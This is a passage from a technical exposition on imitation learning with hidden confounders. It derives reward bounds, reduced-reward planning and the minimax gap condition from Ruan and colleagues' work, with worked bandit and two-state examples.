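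Recording more of what the expert saw does not narrow the intervals on average. Suppose the records include the coin in the xor bandit. When the coin shows 0, the expert always plays 1, so the reward of playing 1 is known exactly. When it shows 1, the expert never plays 1, so the interval for playing 1 is the full range from 0 to 1. Averaged over the coin, the reward of always playing 1 still lies between 0.5 and 1. The same holds in general, because the shares of missing visits within the finer states average out to the share in the original state. Recording the coin still helps the imitator, which can now react to it, choose the action with the exactly known reward each time, and earn 1.

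### When nobody recorded the rewards

Imitation usually starts from states and actions only, so R̃ is unknown too, and each member of the reward family has its own interval for R. Suppose the imitator knows only that the risky action's nominal reward is at least 0.8. A member with R̃ = 0.8 confines R to between 0.44 and 0.89, and a member with R̃ = 1 confines it to between 0.55 and 1. Across the family, R can therefore lie anywhere from 0.44 to 1. If the family allows every nominal reward from 0 to 1, R can also take any value in that range, and the propensities do not narrow it.

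The family can also link the rewards of different actions, and merging the intervals throws that link away. Take a family with two members, again for the 55:45 record:

| Member | R̃ risky | R̃ safe | Lower end, risky | Lower end, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.385 | 0.405 |

The lowest values in the two right-hand columns are 0.385 and 0.27, but they belong to different members and can't both hold in one environment. An imitator that plays each action half the time earns at least 0.41 if the first member is true and at least 0.395 if the second is, so it is guaranteed at least 0.395. Merging the intervals first would give a guarantee of only 0.33. The sound procedure is to fix a member, compute its bounds for all states and actions, and only then look for the least favourable member.

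The family contains nominal rewards. A passenger who rates hard braking after years of riding with a good driver has mostly seen it when something ahead required it, so the rating is an estimate of R̃. If an engineer enters it as R, the imitator will assign the same reward to braking on an empty road.

### What the range contributes

The data give no information about M, so only the limits a and b constrain the rewards for the missing visits. Ruan and colleagues set these limits to 0 and 1 "without loss of generality". This is right in the sense that adding the same constant to every reward and to both limits moves both ends of every interval by that constant and leaves comparisons between actions unchanged. Multiplying the rewards and limits by a positive number also preserves these comparisons. Any bounded reward can therefore be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, provided that the original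 limits really do bound it.

A floor that is lower than necessary keeps the bounds valid but makes them looser. If the engineer in the safe-and-risky problem allows for rewards down to −1, the lower end drops from 0.55 to 0.10 for the risky action and from 0.27 to −0.28 for the safe one. Lowering the floor by one unit reduces the lower end by 1 − P, so it falls most for rarely chosen actions. This can change which action looks best in the worst case. Suppose the expert chooses action A 60% of the time with a nominal reward of 0.5, and action B 40% of the time with a nominal reward of 0.9. With a floor of 0, the lower ends are 0.30 for A and 0.36 for B. With a floor of −1, they are −0.10 and −0.24, so a cautious imitator switches from B to A even though the records are the same.

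Setting the floor too high is worse, because the lower end of the interval may then exceed the true reward, and the mistake may not be visible in the records. In the xor bandit, for example, every recorded reward is 1. Someone who took the lowest recorded reward as the floor would conclude that each action earns exactly 1 when imposed, twice the true figure. A good expert avoids the bad outcomes that determine the floor, so the floor has to come from a source other than the expert's own rewards.

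Potential shaping also changes the bounds. In the earlier car example, it adds 0.9 for moving from near to far and subtracts 1 for moving back. Suppose the expert makes the move half the time in each state, each move has a nominal reward of 0.6, and rewards cannot fall below 0. Without shaping, the lower bound for each move is 0.3.

With shaping, the nominal reward of moving to "far" becomes 1.5. If the floor stays at 0, the lower end is 0.75, and removing the bonus of 0.9 leaves −0.15 in the original units, a bound that is still true but useless. For the move back to "near", the nominal reward becomes −0.4 and the lower end −0.2. Adding back the loss of 1 gives 0.8, but this bound is false, since the original reward could be as low as 0.3. The floor of 0 no longer applies because shaped rewards for this move can be as low as −1.

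The remedy is to move the floor separately for each state and action, by the average bonus for that pair. This works as long as the hidden cause doesn't also affect the next state. For the move to "far", the floor becomes 0.9 and the lower end 1.2, and removing the bonus gives 0.3 again. For the move back, a floor of −1 also gives 0.3 once the bonus is removed. A single floor of −1 for both moves would be valid, but it would weaken the bound for the move to "far" even further, to −0.65. An engineer therefore can't take a reward inferred from behaviour, whose potential is unknown, assume it lies between 0 and 1, and compute bounds from it.

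### What an optimal expert adds

The natural bounds hold even if the expert performs badly. Most people who learn from an expert believe the expert performs well, and in a problem with one decision we can calculate how much that belief narrows the bounds.

Suppose the expert sees U and always takes the action with the highest reward for that value of U. On every visit to s, action x would then have earned no more than the expert did. Averaging over all visits gives

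R(s,x) ≤ Σ_{x′} P(x′|s) R̃(s,x′)

The right-hand side is the expert's average reward in s. This bound is never higher than the natural upper bound, because it uses the reward the expert received on visits when the expert chose another action, while the natural bound uses 1 for those visits. It can't be lowered further, since if all actions give the same reward on each visit, every choice is optimal and every action's R equals the expert's average.

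Assuming that the expert is optimal doesn't change the lower end of the interval. In the environment built earlier, with every c set to 0, any departure from the expert's choice earns no reward, so the imitator's worst case is compatible with an expert who chooses as well as anyone could. Optimality rules out environments in which an imposed action beats the expert on average, but a guarantee for the imitator must cover those in which the action does worse.

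In the xor bandit the expert averages 1, so the cap changes nothing. In the safe-and-risky problem the expert averages 0.82, so the cap shrinks the risky action's interval from 0.55–1 to 0.55–0.82. The safe action's interval doesn't change, because its upper end was already 0.82, since the risky action earned the maximum whenever the expert chose it.

The Utah records give more room for improvement because the outcomes were poor. Tabarrok describes the matching assumption in Manski and Nagin's study, which they call outcome optimization, as judges choosing whichever sentence makes reoffending less likely. The judges' average reward in these data is 0.39, so the upper end for residential treatment falls from 0.92 to 0.39, and the upper end for the alternative falls from 0.47 to 0.39. The lower ends don't change. For juveniles with two or more earlier referrals, the possible effect of residential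 treatment ranged from reducing reoffending by 65 percentage points to increasing it by 35. Under outcome optimization, it ranges from a reduction of 4 points to an increase of 13.

How far we can trust this result depends on whether the judges actually chose that way. Manski and Nagin also considered a rival model, skimming, in which judges send the worst offenders to residential treatment regardless of whether it helps. For the same group of juveniles, that model allows anything from a cut of 65 points to a rise of 2, which leaves little room for harm, whereas the first model left little room for a benefit. Tabarrok concludes that the answer depends much more on the assumption about the judges than on the data.

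With more than one decision, the cap can fail. An optimal expert may accept a low reward now to reach a better state later, as when a driver brakes early to avoid a queue. If braking earns 0.2 immediately and coasting would have earned 0.7, the immediate reward of coasting exceeds anything the expert collects in that state. The lower end still holds because its derivation assumes nothing about what the expert is trying to achieve.

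## From reward bounds to a guaranteed return

The lower end of each interval is the lowest average reward an action can earn in one state. A policy's return also depends on how often it reaches each state. Assume for now that the hidden cause affects only the reward, so the imitator can learn the transitions T from the demonstrations. Assume also that the imitator is given the nominal reward R̃.

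### What a policy is sure to earn

A policy's return is the sum of R(s,x)π(x|s)ρ_π(s) over all states and actions. The imitator can compute ρ_π for any policy before trying it, because the visits satisfy

ρ_π(s′) = P(S₁ = s′) + γ Σ_{s,x} T(s,x,s′) π(x|s) ρ_π(s)

The discounted visits to a state are the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. That leaves R as the only unknown. Visits are never negative, so putting the lower end of its interval in place of each R can only reduce the sum. Ruan and colleagues obtain

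E_π[Y₁ + γY₂ + γ²Y₃ + …] ≥ Σ_{s,x} R̃(s,x) P(x|s) π(x|s) ρ_π(s)

A policy's guaranteed return is the right-hand side if the next state depends only on the state, the action and chance events that do not influence the expert's choice. Under this condition, the environment built in the previous section is still valid. Every action in every state there earns exactly the lower end of its reward bounds, while the records stay the same. The policy's return in that environment equals the right-hand side, so no larger return can be guaranteed.

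The product P(x|s)π(x|s) is the probability that the expert and the imitator both pick x when they choose independently in state s. The worst-case environment gives a reward only when they pick the same action.

### Planning with a reduced reward

The guaranteed return has the same form as an ordinary return, with R̃(s,x)P(x|s) where the reward would be. Call this product the reduced reward. If rewards have a floor a other than 0, the bounds in Zhang and Bareinboim make it R̃(s,x)P(x|s) + a[1 − P(x|s)]. To find the policy with the best guarantee, the imitator solves a standard planning problem with the reduced reward, using the value equation

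V(s) = max_x { R̃(s,x)P(x|s) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s,x,s′)V(s′) }

Here V(s) is the best guarantee available from state s. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves that with finitely many states and actions such an equation has exactly one solution. Taking a maximising action in each state gives a policy that is optimal from every starting state, so the imitator never needs to randomise or remember the past. The problem is also a linear program, because the return and the equation for the discounted visits to each state-action pair are both linear in those visits.

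The policy's true return is at least V. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the same reasoning for a harder problem, in which the hidden cause also affects the next state. Its argument is that, in the true environment, the best policy earns at least as much as the pessimistic policy, which earns at least as much as it would in the worst case.

Letting the imitator observe its own rewards and adapt doesn't raise the guarantee. The worst-case environment is itself an ordinary decision process, and no policy can get a return above V in it, even if it remembers its full history. Grand-Clément proves a more general version of this result for any closed, bounded and convex set of possible rewards. Observing rewards could still help in a more favourable environment, where the imitator might discover that an action it had avoided gives a high reward.

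Planning with the reduced reward favours actions that the expert takes often. An action with a nominal reward of 1 that the expert takes 10% of the time has a reduced reward of 0.10. An action with a nominal reward of 0.2 that the expert takes 90% of the time has a reduced reward of 0.18, so the imitator chooses the second action if both lead to the same states.

The expert's return needs no lower bound. It is

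Σ_{s,x} R̃(s,x) P(x|s) ρ(s)

and every quantity in it comes from R̃ or the demonstrations. All environments that fit the records agree on this number. While R̃ is fixed, then, the policy with the highest guarantee also has the smallest worst-case gap to the expert.

### Why one decision is never enough

With a single decision, the imitator meets the same states as the expert, and we can compare the two one state at a time. The expert collects the sum of the reduced rewards, Σ_x R̃(s,x)P(x|s). The imitator's guarantee is only a weighted average of them, Σ_x π(x|s)R̃(s,x)P(x|s). The difference is

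Σ_x R̃(s,x) P(x|s) [1 − π(x|s)]

No term here can be negative. Suppose there are at least two actions, the expert takes each with positive probability, and each has a positive nominal reward. Since π can't equal 1 for more than one action, at least one term is positive, so the guarantee is below the expert's return for every policy. Ruan and colleagues give this argument as their one-step example.

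The imitator does best by choosing the action with the largest reduced reward. It then falls short of the expert by the sum of the other actions' reduced rewards, which is what the expert earned when it took those actions. With a floor of a, the shortfall after choosing x is the sum of P(x′|s)[R̃(s,x′) − a] over the other actions, so the proof actually requires nominal rewards above the floor. The shortfall is zero if the expert's other actions earned only the floor.

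The shortfall can be large even when no confounder exists. Suppose a driver always brakes and earns 0.8, which guarantees the imitator 0.8. If the car instead has two identical brake pedals and the driver uses each half the time at random, the reduced reward of each pedal is 0.4. Any mixture of the two is then guaranteed only 0.4, although either pedal would still earn 0.8. The guarantee falls because the records can't rule out that the driver had a reason for each choice of pedal.

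In the safe-and-risky problem, the highest guaranteed return is 0.55, from always taking the risky action. The expert's return is 0.82, and the difference of 0.27 is what the expert earned by playing safe. Cloning the expert takes the risky action with probability 0.55 and the safe action with probability 0.45, so it guarantees 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.27, or about 0.42. Always playing safe guarantees only 0.27, although it is actually the better choice.

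The maximin criterion chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, object that it leads to conservative policies. They prefer minimax regret, which measures a policy's loss against the best available policy under the same reward and minimizes the largest possible loss. In the safe-and-risky problem, always taking the risk could lose at most 0.82 − 0.55 = 0.27 compared with playing safe, while always playing safe could lose 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. Taking the risk 73% of the time makes both losses about 0.20.

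That mixture's true return is about 0.56, slightly more than the risky action's, but its guaranteed return is only 0.47. Minimax regret is a reasonable rule for someone who wants to avoid missing a better option. It doesn't help the imitator match the expert, because it measures regret against a policy that also lacks access to the hidden cause.

### How a longer task can make up the shortfall

With several decisions, the imitator can influence which states it meets. Write e(s) for the expert's average reward on a visit to s, which is Σ_x R̃(s,x)P(x|s), and g(s) for the imitator's guaranteed average there, Σ_x π(x|s)R̃(s,x)P(x|s). Adding and subtracting Σ_s e(s)ρ_π(s) splits the difference between the two returns into two parts:

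expert's return − guarantee = Σ_s ρ_π(s)[e(s) − g(s)] − Σ_s e(s)[ρ_π(s) − ρ(s)]

The first sum adds up the single-decision shortfall over the imitator's visits. It is positive under the same conditions as before, and no policy can remove it. The second sum is what the imitator gains by visiting different states from the expert. The imitator's visits and the expert's visits both total 1/(1 − γ), so this gain is positive only if the imitator shifts visits toward states where the expert earns more. The guarantee reaches the expert's return only if the gain is at least as large as the shortfall.

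A clone doesn't make this gain, because it visits every state exactly as often as the expert. Its guarantee, Σ_{s,x} R̃(s,x)P(x|s)²ρ(s), squares the propensity and is below the expert's return when propensities and rewards are positive.

An imitator can be sure of beating only some experts. A guarantee can't exceed the policy's true return, and no policy earns more than an expert who sees U and plans perfectly. So if the guarantee exceeds the expert's return, the expert could have earned more. Such an expert could be one who reacts skilfully to U for immediate reward but pays little attention to where its actions lead.

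### A worked example with two states

Ruan and colleagues simulate a small problem with two states, s0 and s1, two actions, x0 and x1, and rewards of 0 or 1. They give a full set of frequencies for it without a discount factor. Our own calculation here uses γ = 0.9 and an equal chance of starting in either state.

For each state, the source gives the probability of every combination of action, reward and next state. Four of the entries for s0 involve x1:

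| Reward | Next state s0 | Next state s1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0993 | 0.0199 |
| 1 | 0.2001 | 0.3001 |

The four entries add up to the propensity, 0.6194. The bottom row adds up to the reduced reward, 0.5002, which is the probability that the expert takes x1 and receives a reward of 1. The left column adds up to 0.2994, and dividing this by the propensity gives a 0.483 chance of staying in s0. The same steps give the other rows of the next table.

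| State and action | P | R̃ | Reduced reward R̃P | Chance that next state is s0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0, x0 | 0.3806 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.467 |
| s0, x1 | 0.6194 | 0.8076 | 0.5002 | 0.483 |
| s1, x0 | 0.4220 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.678 |
| s1, x1 | 0.5780 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | 0.514 |

Almost all the reward comes from taking x1 in s0. In s1, neither action earns much, but x0 leads back to s0 more often than x1 does. The expert still takes x1 58% of the time in s1.

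Let E(s) be the expert's return from state s. Its average reward is 0.5004 in s0 and 0.0004 in s1, and averaging the transitions over its actions gives

E(s0) = 0.5004 + 0.9[0.477 E(s0) + 0.523 E(s1)]

E(s1) = 0.0004 + 0.9[0.583 E(s0) + 0.417 E(s1)]

The solution is E(s0) ≈ 2.86 and E(s1) ≈ 2.40, an average of 2.63. The clone has the same transitions but smaller guaranteed rewards: 0.3806 × 0.0002 + 0.6194 × 0.5002 ≈ 0.3099 in s0 and 0.0002 in s1. Replacing 0.5004 and 0.0004 with these values gives guaranteed returns of 1.77 from s0 and 1.49 from s1, an average of 1.63.

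Now let the imitator take x1 in s0 and x0 in s1:

V(s0) = 0.5002 + 0.9[0.483 V(s0) + 0.517 V(s1)]

V(s1) = 0.0002 + 0.9[0.678 V(s0) + 0.322 V(s1)]

This gives V(s0) ≈ 3.02 and V(s1) ≈ 2.60, an average of 2.81. To check that no policy has a better guarantee, we change the action in one state at a time and use these values for the return from the next state onward. Taking x0 in s0 gives 2.52 instead of 3.02, and taking x1 in s1 gives 2.53 instead of 2.60. Both changes lower the value, so V(s0) and V(s1) solve the value equation.

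| Policy | From s0 | From s1 | Average | Discounted visits to s0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert (actual return) | 2.86 | 2.40 | 2.63 | 5.25 |
| Clone (guarantee) | 1.77 | 1.49 | 1.63 | 5.25 |
| x1 in both states (guarantee) | 2.74 | 2.25 | 2.50 | 4.99 |
| x1 in s0, x0 in s1 (guarantee) | 3.02 | 2.60 | 2.81 | 5.62 |

The best policy is guaranteed to beat the expert from either starting state, so this result doesn't depend on the two states being equally likely. The policy that takes x1 everywhere earns almost the same reward per visit to s0 but visits it less often, and its guaranteed return is below the expert's return.

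In the two-part formula, the gain comes from the best policy making about 0.37 more discounted visits to s0 than the expert. Each is worth 0.50 more than a visit to s1, so the gain is about 0.185. Subtracting the shortfall of 0.0002 on each of 10 discounted visits, or 0.002 in all, leaves a guarantee about 0.183 above the expert's return. With a per-visit shortfall this small, the imitator would do slightly better than the expert even at a discount factor of 0.01.

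Few problems would be this favourable. The shortfall is so small because the expert earns almost nothing from x0 in s0. If we raise the nominal reward of that action and change nothing else, the best guarantee stays at 2.81, because the imitator doesn't use the action, but the expert's return rises by about 0.2 for every 0.1 added. Once the nominal reward passes about 0.09, no policy can guarantee the expert's return. The nominal reward of x1 is 0.81, so the imitator can lose its guarantee even when the expert earns far less from x0 than from x1.

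The figure of 2.81 is also a poor estimate of what the policy will earn. If every reward were at the upper end of its interval, the same policy would earn about 7.48, and the records are consistent with any value between the two. The policy's advantage over the expert, however, comes entirely from x0 leading back to s0 more often than x1 does. If a hidden cause had influenced both the expert's choice in s1 and the next state, an imitator that imposed x0 might return to s0 less often than the expert did after choosing x0.

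## The minimax objective and when its guarantee holds

The imitator in the two-state problem knew the nominal reward. Demonstrations usually leave rewards out, so in practice the imitator has a family of candidates, and a policy that suits one candidate may do badly under another. Ruan and colleagues have the imitator prepare for the least favourable one. Their Theorem 2 covers problems where a hidden cause affects the reward but not the next state. It defines

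ν* = min_π max_{R̃∈𝓡} Σ_{s,x} R̃(s,x) P(x|s) [ρ(s) − π(x|s)ρ_π(s)]

If the family 𝓡 contains the true nominal reward and ν* ≤ 0, then the policy that attains ν* earns at least as much as the expert.

The expert's part of the sum is the same as in the standard program. The imitator's part has an extra factor P(x|s), because the imitator is guaranteed only the reduced reward R̃P. A clone, which scores zero in the standard program, therefore has a positive score here whenever the expert earns reward from an action it doesn't always take.

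### The proof

In any environment that fits the records, a policy π earns at least Σ R̃Pπρ_π, and the expert earns exactly Σ R̃Pρ. The imitator's shortfall is therefore at most the sum in the program, evaluated at that environment's nominal reward. The imitator doesn't know which member of the family that reward is, but the sum can't exceed its maximum over the family, which is ν* for the policy that solves the program. If ν* is zero or negative, that policy earns at least as much as the expert.

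So far the argument uses only the lower bound on each interventional reward. Ruan and colleagues make the stronger claim that ν* equals the smallest worst-case gap any policy can achieve. This requires a single environment in which all the lower bounds are attained, since otherwise ν* would overstate that gap. Their proof substitutes the lower bounds without showing that such an environment exists. The environment built earlier, where any departure from the expert's choice earns nothing, provides one for every member with values between 0 and 1.

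If ν* is positive, the stronger claim implies that every policy falls short of the expert by at least ν* in some environment that fits the records and the family. The policy that solves the program might still match the expert in the actual environment, and it can't fall short by more than ν*. Someone willing to accept that loss could still use it.

The imitator can compute ν* before it acts, because the propensities, transitions and expert visits all come from the demonstrations. If linear inequalities describe the family, this computation is a linear program.

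### What the condition requires

Ruan and colleagues don't characterise the problems in which ν* is zero or negative, so we do that here. We write d(s,x) for π(x|s)ρ_π(s), the imitator's discounted visits to a state-action pair. The sum in the program is linear in each of d and R̃ when the other is fixed. The feasible values of d form a polytope, a convex region with flat faces. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) also uses this polytope to analyse rewards.

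Now enlarge the family to its convex hull, which consists of all weighted averages of its members. This leaves ν* unchanged, because a linear function is never larger at an average than at the best of the points averaged. If the family is closed and bounded, the minimax theorem then lets us swap the order of play:

ν* = max over R̃ in the hull of [expert's return under R̃ − best guaranteed return under R̃]

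So ν* ≤ 0 exactly when, for every reward in the hull, some policy's guaranteed return is at least the expert's return. The policy can differ between rewards. If the condition holds, then by the theorem a single policy achieves this for all of them.

Checking the members alone isn't enough. Suppose an expert facing a single decision takes each of two actions half the time, and the family has two members. In the first, action 0 has a nominal reward of 1 and action 1 has 0. In the second, the rewards are swapped. The expert earns 0.5 under both. An imitator that knew which member was true could play the rewarding action every time and have a guarantee of 0.5, matching the expert.

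The average of the two members gives both actions a reward of 0.5. The expert still earns 0.5, but no policy has a guarantee above 0.25, so ν* is 0.25. We can confirm this without the theorem, because an imitator that plays action 0 with probability p has a guarantee of 0.5p under the first member and 0.5(1 − p) under the second, and the lower of these is at most 0.25.

If the family contains every average of its members, a positive ν* means that there is a single environment in which every policy fails. The two-member example has no such environment. Each of its two environments has a policy that succeeds in it, but the imitator fails because it has to choose a policy without information about which environment it is in.

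### One constant reward breaks the guarantee

Suppose the family contains a reward that equals the same positive number c in every state and for every action. The expert then earns c at each step, for a return of c/(1 − γ). The imitator's reduced reward is cP(x|s). If p is the largest propensity anywhere, its guaranteed return is at most cp/(1 − γ), which gives

ν* ≥ c(1 − p)/(1 − γ)

This is positive if the expert varies its action in every state. An imitator could avoid a positive value only by staying, from the first step on, in states where the expert always takes the same action.

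In the two-state problem with γ = 0.9, a constant reward of 0.5 gives the expert a value of 5.0. The largest propensity is 0.6194, so no imitator's guarantee exceeds 3.10, and solving the value equation gives a best guarantee of 2.99. When the family contains only the true nominal reward, ν* is −0.18. Adding this constant reward raises ν* to 2.01.

By the same reasoning, ν* is also positive if some member's smallest nominal reward is more than p times its largest, so the reward doesn't have to be exactly constant. In the two-state problem, a member whose nominal rewards all lie between 0.5 and 0.8 is enough. The hull may also contain a constant reward when neither candidate reward is constant. For example, if an imitator can't tell whether the true reward is R̃ or 1 − R̃, the average of the two is the constant 0.5.

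Constant rewards are a familiar problem in inverse reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues collect the rewards under which each of several imperfect demonstrators falls short of optimal by no more than a stated amount. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink this set, but it never removes the constant reward, because every behaviour is optimal under a constant reward. They call such rewards degenerate and look for ways to avoid selecting them.

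Excluding constant rewards from the family is harder to justify when there is a hidden cause. A constant *nominal* reward means that the expert does equally well whichever action it picks, but the choice of action can still matter. In the xor bandit, both nominal rewards are 1, yet the wrong action for a given coin earns nothing. An expert who reads the hidden cause accurately may well have similar nominal rewards across its actions, and excluding constant rewards assumes that the expert isn't like that.

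The problem is worse when the family of rewards is unbounded. When Ruan and colleagues turn their program into an algorithm, they start from all real-valued rewards. That family includes arbitrarily large constants, so the program as written has an infinite value if the expert varies its action in every state. They subtract a penalty for complex rewards, which keeps the value finite, but a penalised value of zero or less then shows only that the shortfall is no larger than the penalty on the true reward.

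Lazzati and Metelli (2025) face a similar problem without any confounder in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. The rewards that explain an expert's behaviour form an unbounded set, and the worst-case loss over that set is infinite for every policy. One remedy is to keep only rewards between −1 and 1, but they point out that it isn't clear what bias this restriction introduces.

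### How narrow the family has to be

The two-state problem shows how much the imitator would need to know. Its best policy takes x1 in s0 and x0 in s1. The policy's gap to the expert, in the worst environment for a given nominal reward, is

2.00 R̃(s0,x0) − 0.23 R̃(s0,x1) + 0.16 R̃(s1,x0) + 2.75 R̃(s1,x1)

Each coefficient is P(x|s) times the difference between the expert's visits to the state and the imitator's visits to the pair. The imitator never takes x0 in s0 or x1 in s1, so everything the expert earned from those two actions counts against the imitator. Only x1 in s0 has a negative coefficient, because the imitator takes it 5.62 times, more than the expert's 5.25 visits to s0. This gives the imitator a small advantage, which has to offset the other three terms.

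| Family of nominal rewards | ν* |
|---|---|
| The true nominal reward only | −0.18 |
| At least 0.7 for x1 in s0, at most 0.03 for the other pairs | −0.01 |
| At least 0.7 for x1 in s0, at most 0.04 for the other pairs | 0.04 |
| The true nominal reward and the constant 0.5 | 2.01 |
| Every function with values from 0 to 1 | 4.05 |

To have a guarantee, the imitator must know beforehand that three of the four nominal rewards are close to zero, which it can't learn from demonstrations without rewards. In the second row, the margin is so small that a modest error in the estimated transitions could also reverse the sign.

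Widening a family can only raise ν*, while narrowing it risks leaving out the true reward, in which case the theorem's guarantee no longer holds. Using the theorem therefore requires substantive knowledge of the reward, for example that a certain action always earns zero reward in a certain state. A general restriction such as "rewards lie between 0 and 1" doesn't help. Assuming that the expert is optimal doesn't exclude a constant nominal reward either, since an expert who earns c at every step is optimal if every other choice would have earned nothing.

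Ruan and colleagues write in their abstract that their two algorithms obtain policies "guaranteed to achieve expert performance". For confounded rewards, Theorem 2 supports this only when ν* ≤ 0, a condition the abstract leaves out. They do say in the paper that solutions with ν* ≤ 0 exist, and they point to their experiments. One of these is the two-state problem, where ν* is negative if the imitator knows the nominal reward. But the one-step problem they use to illustrate an impossibility result also falls under Theorem 2, since with no next state only the reward can be confounded. So when the reward is confounded and the transitions are known, the expert can sometimes be matched, depending on the propensities, the transitions and the family.

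### Gap, return and regret

Minimising the worst-case gap is one of three natural objectives for an imitator that can't identify its environment. The other two are maximising its lowest possible return and minimising its largest regret. Its regret in an environment is how much less return it gets than the best policy for that environment that sees only the recorded state.

When the nominal reward is known, the first two objectives give the same policy, which always takes the risk in the safe-and-risky problem. The minimax-regret policy takes it only 73% of the time, and its largest regret is about 0.197.

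That figure is the product of the most the risky action could gain over the safe one, 0.73, and the most the safe action could gain over the risky one, 0.27. For a single choice where the expert always picks one of two actions and rewards run from 0 to 1, these two numbers add up to 1, so the largest regret under the best mixture never exceeds 0.25.

Randomising affects the worst-case regret here. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026), a paper on choosing who should receive a treatment, derives a minimax-regret rule that either treats a person or doesn't. In its main case, the rule compares the midpoint of the bounds with a threshold. The risky action's advantage over the safe one lies between −0.27 and 0.73, so the midpoint is 0.23. With a threshold of zero, a rule of this kind would always choose the risky action, and its regret could be as high as 0.27.

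Once the nominal reward is uncertain, the three objectives can each lead to a different policy. Suppose a driver stays in lane half the time and overtakes the other half. Staying in lane has a nominal reward of 0.2. Overtaking has a nominal reward of 1 if arriving early matters and 0.1 if it doesn't, and the imitator doesn't know which is true. The reduced reward for staying in lane is 0.10 in both cases, and the reduced reward for overtaking is 0.50 if arriving early matters and 0.05 if it doesn't. The driver therefore earns 0.60 in the first case and 0.15 in the second.

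| Objective | Policy it selects | Lowest return | Largest gap | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case return | Always stay | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Worst-case gap | Always overtake | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Worst-case regret | Stay 38% of the time | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

The lowest return occurs when arriving early doesn't matter and all rewards are low. An imitator that maximises this return gives up a possible 0.50 to gain 0.05 in that case. Under the gap objective, the same case is harmless because the driver's return is low there too. The gap objective therefore suits someone who wants to do as well as the driver, although the policy it selects here still has no guarantee, since ν* is 0.10.

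Worst-case return has another weakness when the rewards come from behaviour. Adding a constant to every reward in one member of the family, and to that member's floor, raises the expert's return and the imitator's guaranteed return by the same amount, so neither the gap nor the regret changes. The member's worst-case return does change, and the imitator may switch policies as a result. Behaviour doesn't reveal the level of rewards, so worst-case return depends on a number that the imitator's data can't supply. All three objectives are still sensitive to scale, so doubling one member's rewards gives that member more influence.

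A policy with no regret can still do worse than the expert, as every policy does in the xor bandit. In the two-state problem, the best policy is certain to outperform the expert but might do much worse than some other policy if an action it avoids has a high reward. Regret is also harder to compute than the gap because, as Lazzati and Metelli explain, finding the worst reward means maximising a convex function, which is generally hard. The gap is linear in the reward, so its worst case over a family with linear constraints is easy to find.

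### Minimax methods without a hidden cause

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) also prepares for the worst reward in a set, but assumes that the expert and the imitator have the same reward function. It starts from feedback about an unknown reward, such as demonstrations or comparisons between two trajectories. Each piece of feedback rules out some rewards, and the rest form the feasible set. An application is a use for the reward, with a loss that depends on the true reward. The learner picks the output whose largest loss over the feasible set is smallest. The paper calls this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for the application.

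How uninformative feedback is depends on what it is used for. Suppose the loss for imitation is the absolute difference between the expert's return and the imitator's. Copying the expert's policy makes this loss zero under every reward, so with unlimited demonstrations the uninformativeness for imitation is zero however large the feasible set, though it can be large for planning in a new environment. When there is a hidden cause, we can take the loss to be the expert's return minus the imitator's guaranteed return. The corresponding value is then ν*, and copying no longer brings it to zero.

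Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles one application, estimating how much better one policy is than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in return that the feasible set allows and outputs the midpoint, so the error is at most half the distance between them. In their demonstration, an agent moves along a three-lane road for five steps and passes balls, squares and triangles, whose values to a simulated person are unknown. After six pieces of feedback, the advantage of always moving right over always moving left could lie anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL outputs 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82, and the true figure is 0.39. A method that picked an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have been wrong by 1.64.

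With finite data, Rob-ReL's loss exceeds the uninformativeness by at most a chosen tolerance, with high probability. The number of samples required grows polynomially with the problem size and the inverse of the tolerance. The proof covers the comparison of two policies and assumes that at least one reward satisfies all the feedback with some margin. Lazzati and Metelli name the lack of algorithms for other applications as their main limitation. More feedback can shrink their feasible set. In the confounded problem, feedback about nominal rewards could also shrink the family, but the imitator would still have to allow for the worst value of every reward it did not observe.

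*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) uses "minimax" in a different sense. Its method learns a reward from an expert in one environment and uses it to plan in another with different transitions. The reward is fixed in advance by an anchor, an assumption about the average reward in each state under some reference policy, so there is no set of rewards for an adversary to choose from. The method instead minimises over candidate value functions and maximises over test functions, which detect where a candidate fails to satisfy the value equation.

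Hao and colleagues mainly compare two methods: learning the reward first and then planning with it, and solving both problems together. In the two-stage method, any error from the first stage passes directly into the second. Solving them jointly cancels the leading part of that error, though not the error from estimating the transitions. They tested both methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions. With 2,500 expert episodes, the joint method reduced the mean squared error of the estimated values in the new environment from 83.4 to 6.7. The regret of the resulting policies differed much less, at 0.168 against 0.171.

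They prove that the estimation error shrinks as both datasets grow, and that the regret of the resulting policy shrinks with it. These results require an expert that follows the maximum-entropy model on the recorded state, data that cover the situations the new policy will meet, and a correct anchor. They control only statistical uncertainty. The ν* of 4.05 for the unrestricted family in the two-state problem already assumes exact frequencies, so more demonstrations would not change it.

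## An adversarial algorithm for confounded rewards, and its tests

In a small problem, a linear program can find the policy that solves Theorem 2. A driving task has far too many states for that, so engineers usually use adversarial training such as GAIL. Ruan and colleagues adapt GAIL to confounded rewards and call the result CAIL-R. It still assumes that the hidden cause does not affect the transitions.

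### How CAIL-R works

Write ρ(s,x) for the expert's discounted visits to a state-action pair and ρ_π(s,x) for the imitator's. For a candidate reward r, the gap in Theorem 2 is

Σ r(s,x) [ρ(s,x) − P(x|s)ρ_π(s,x)]

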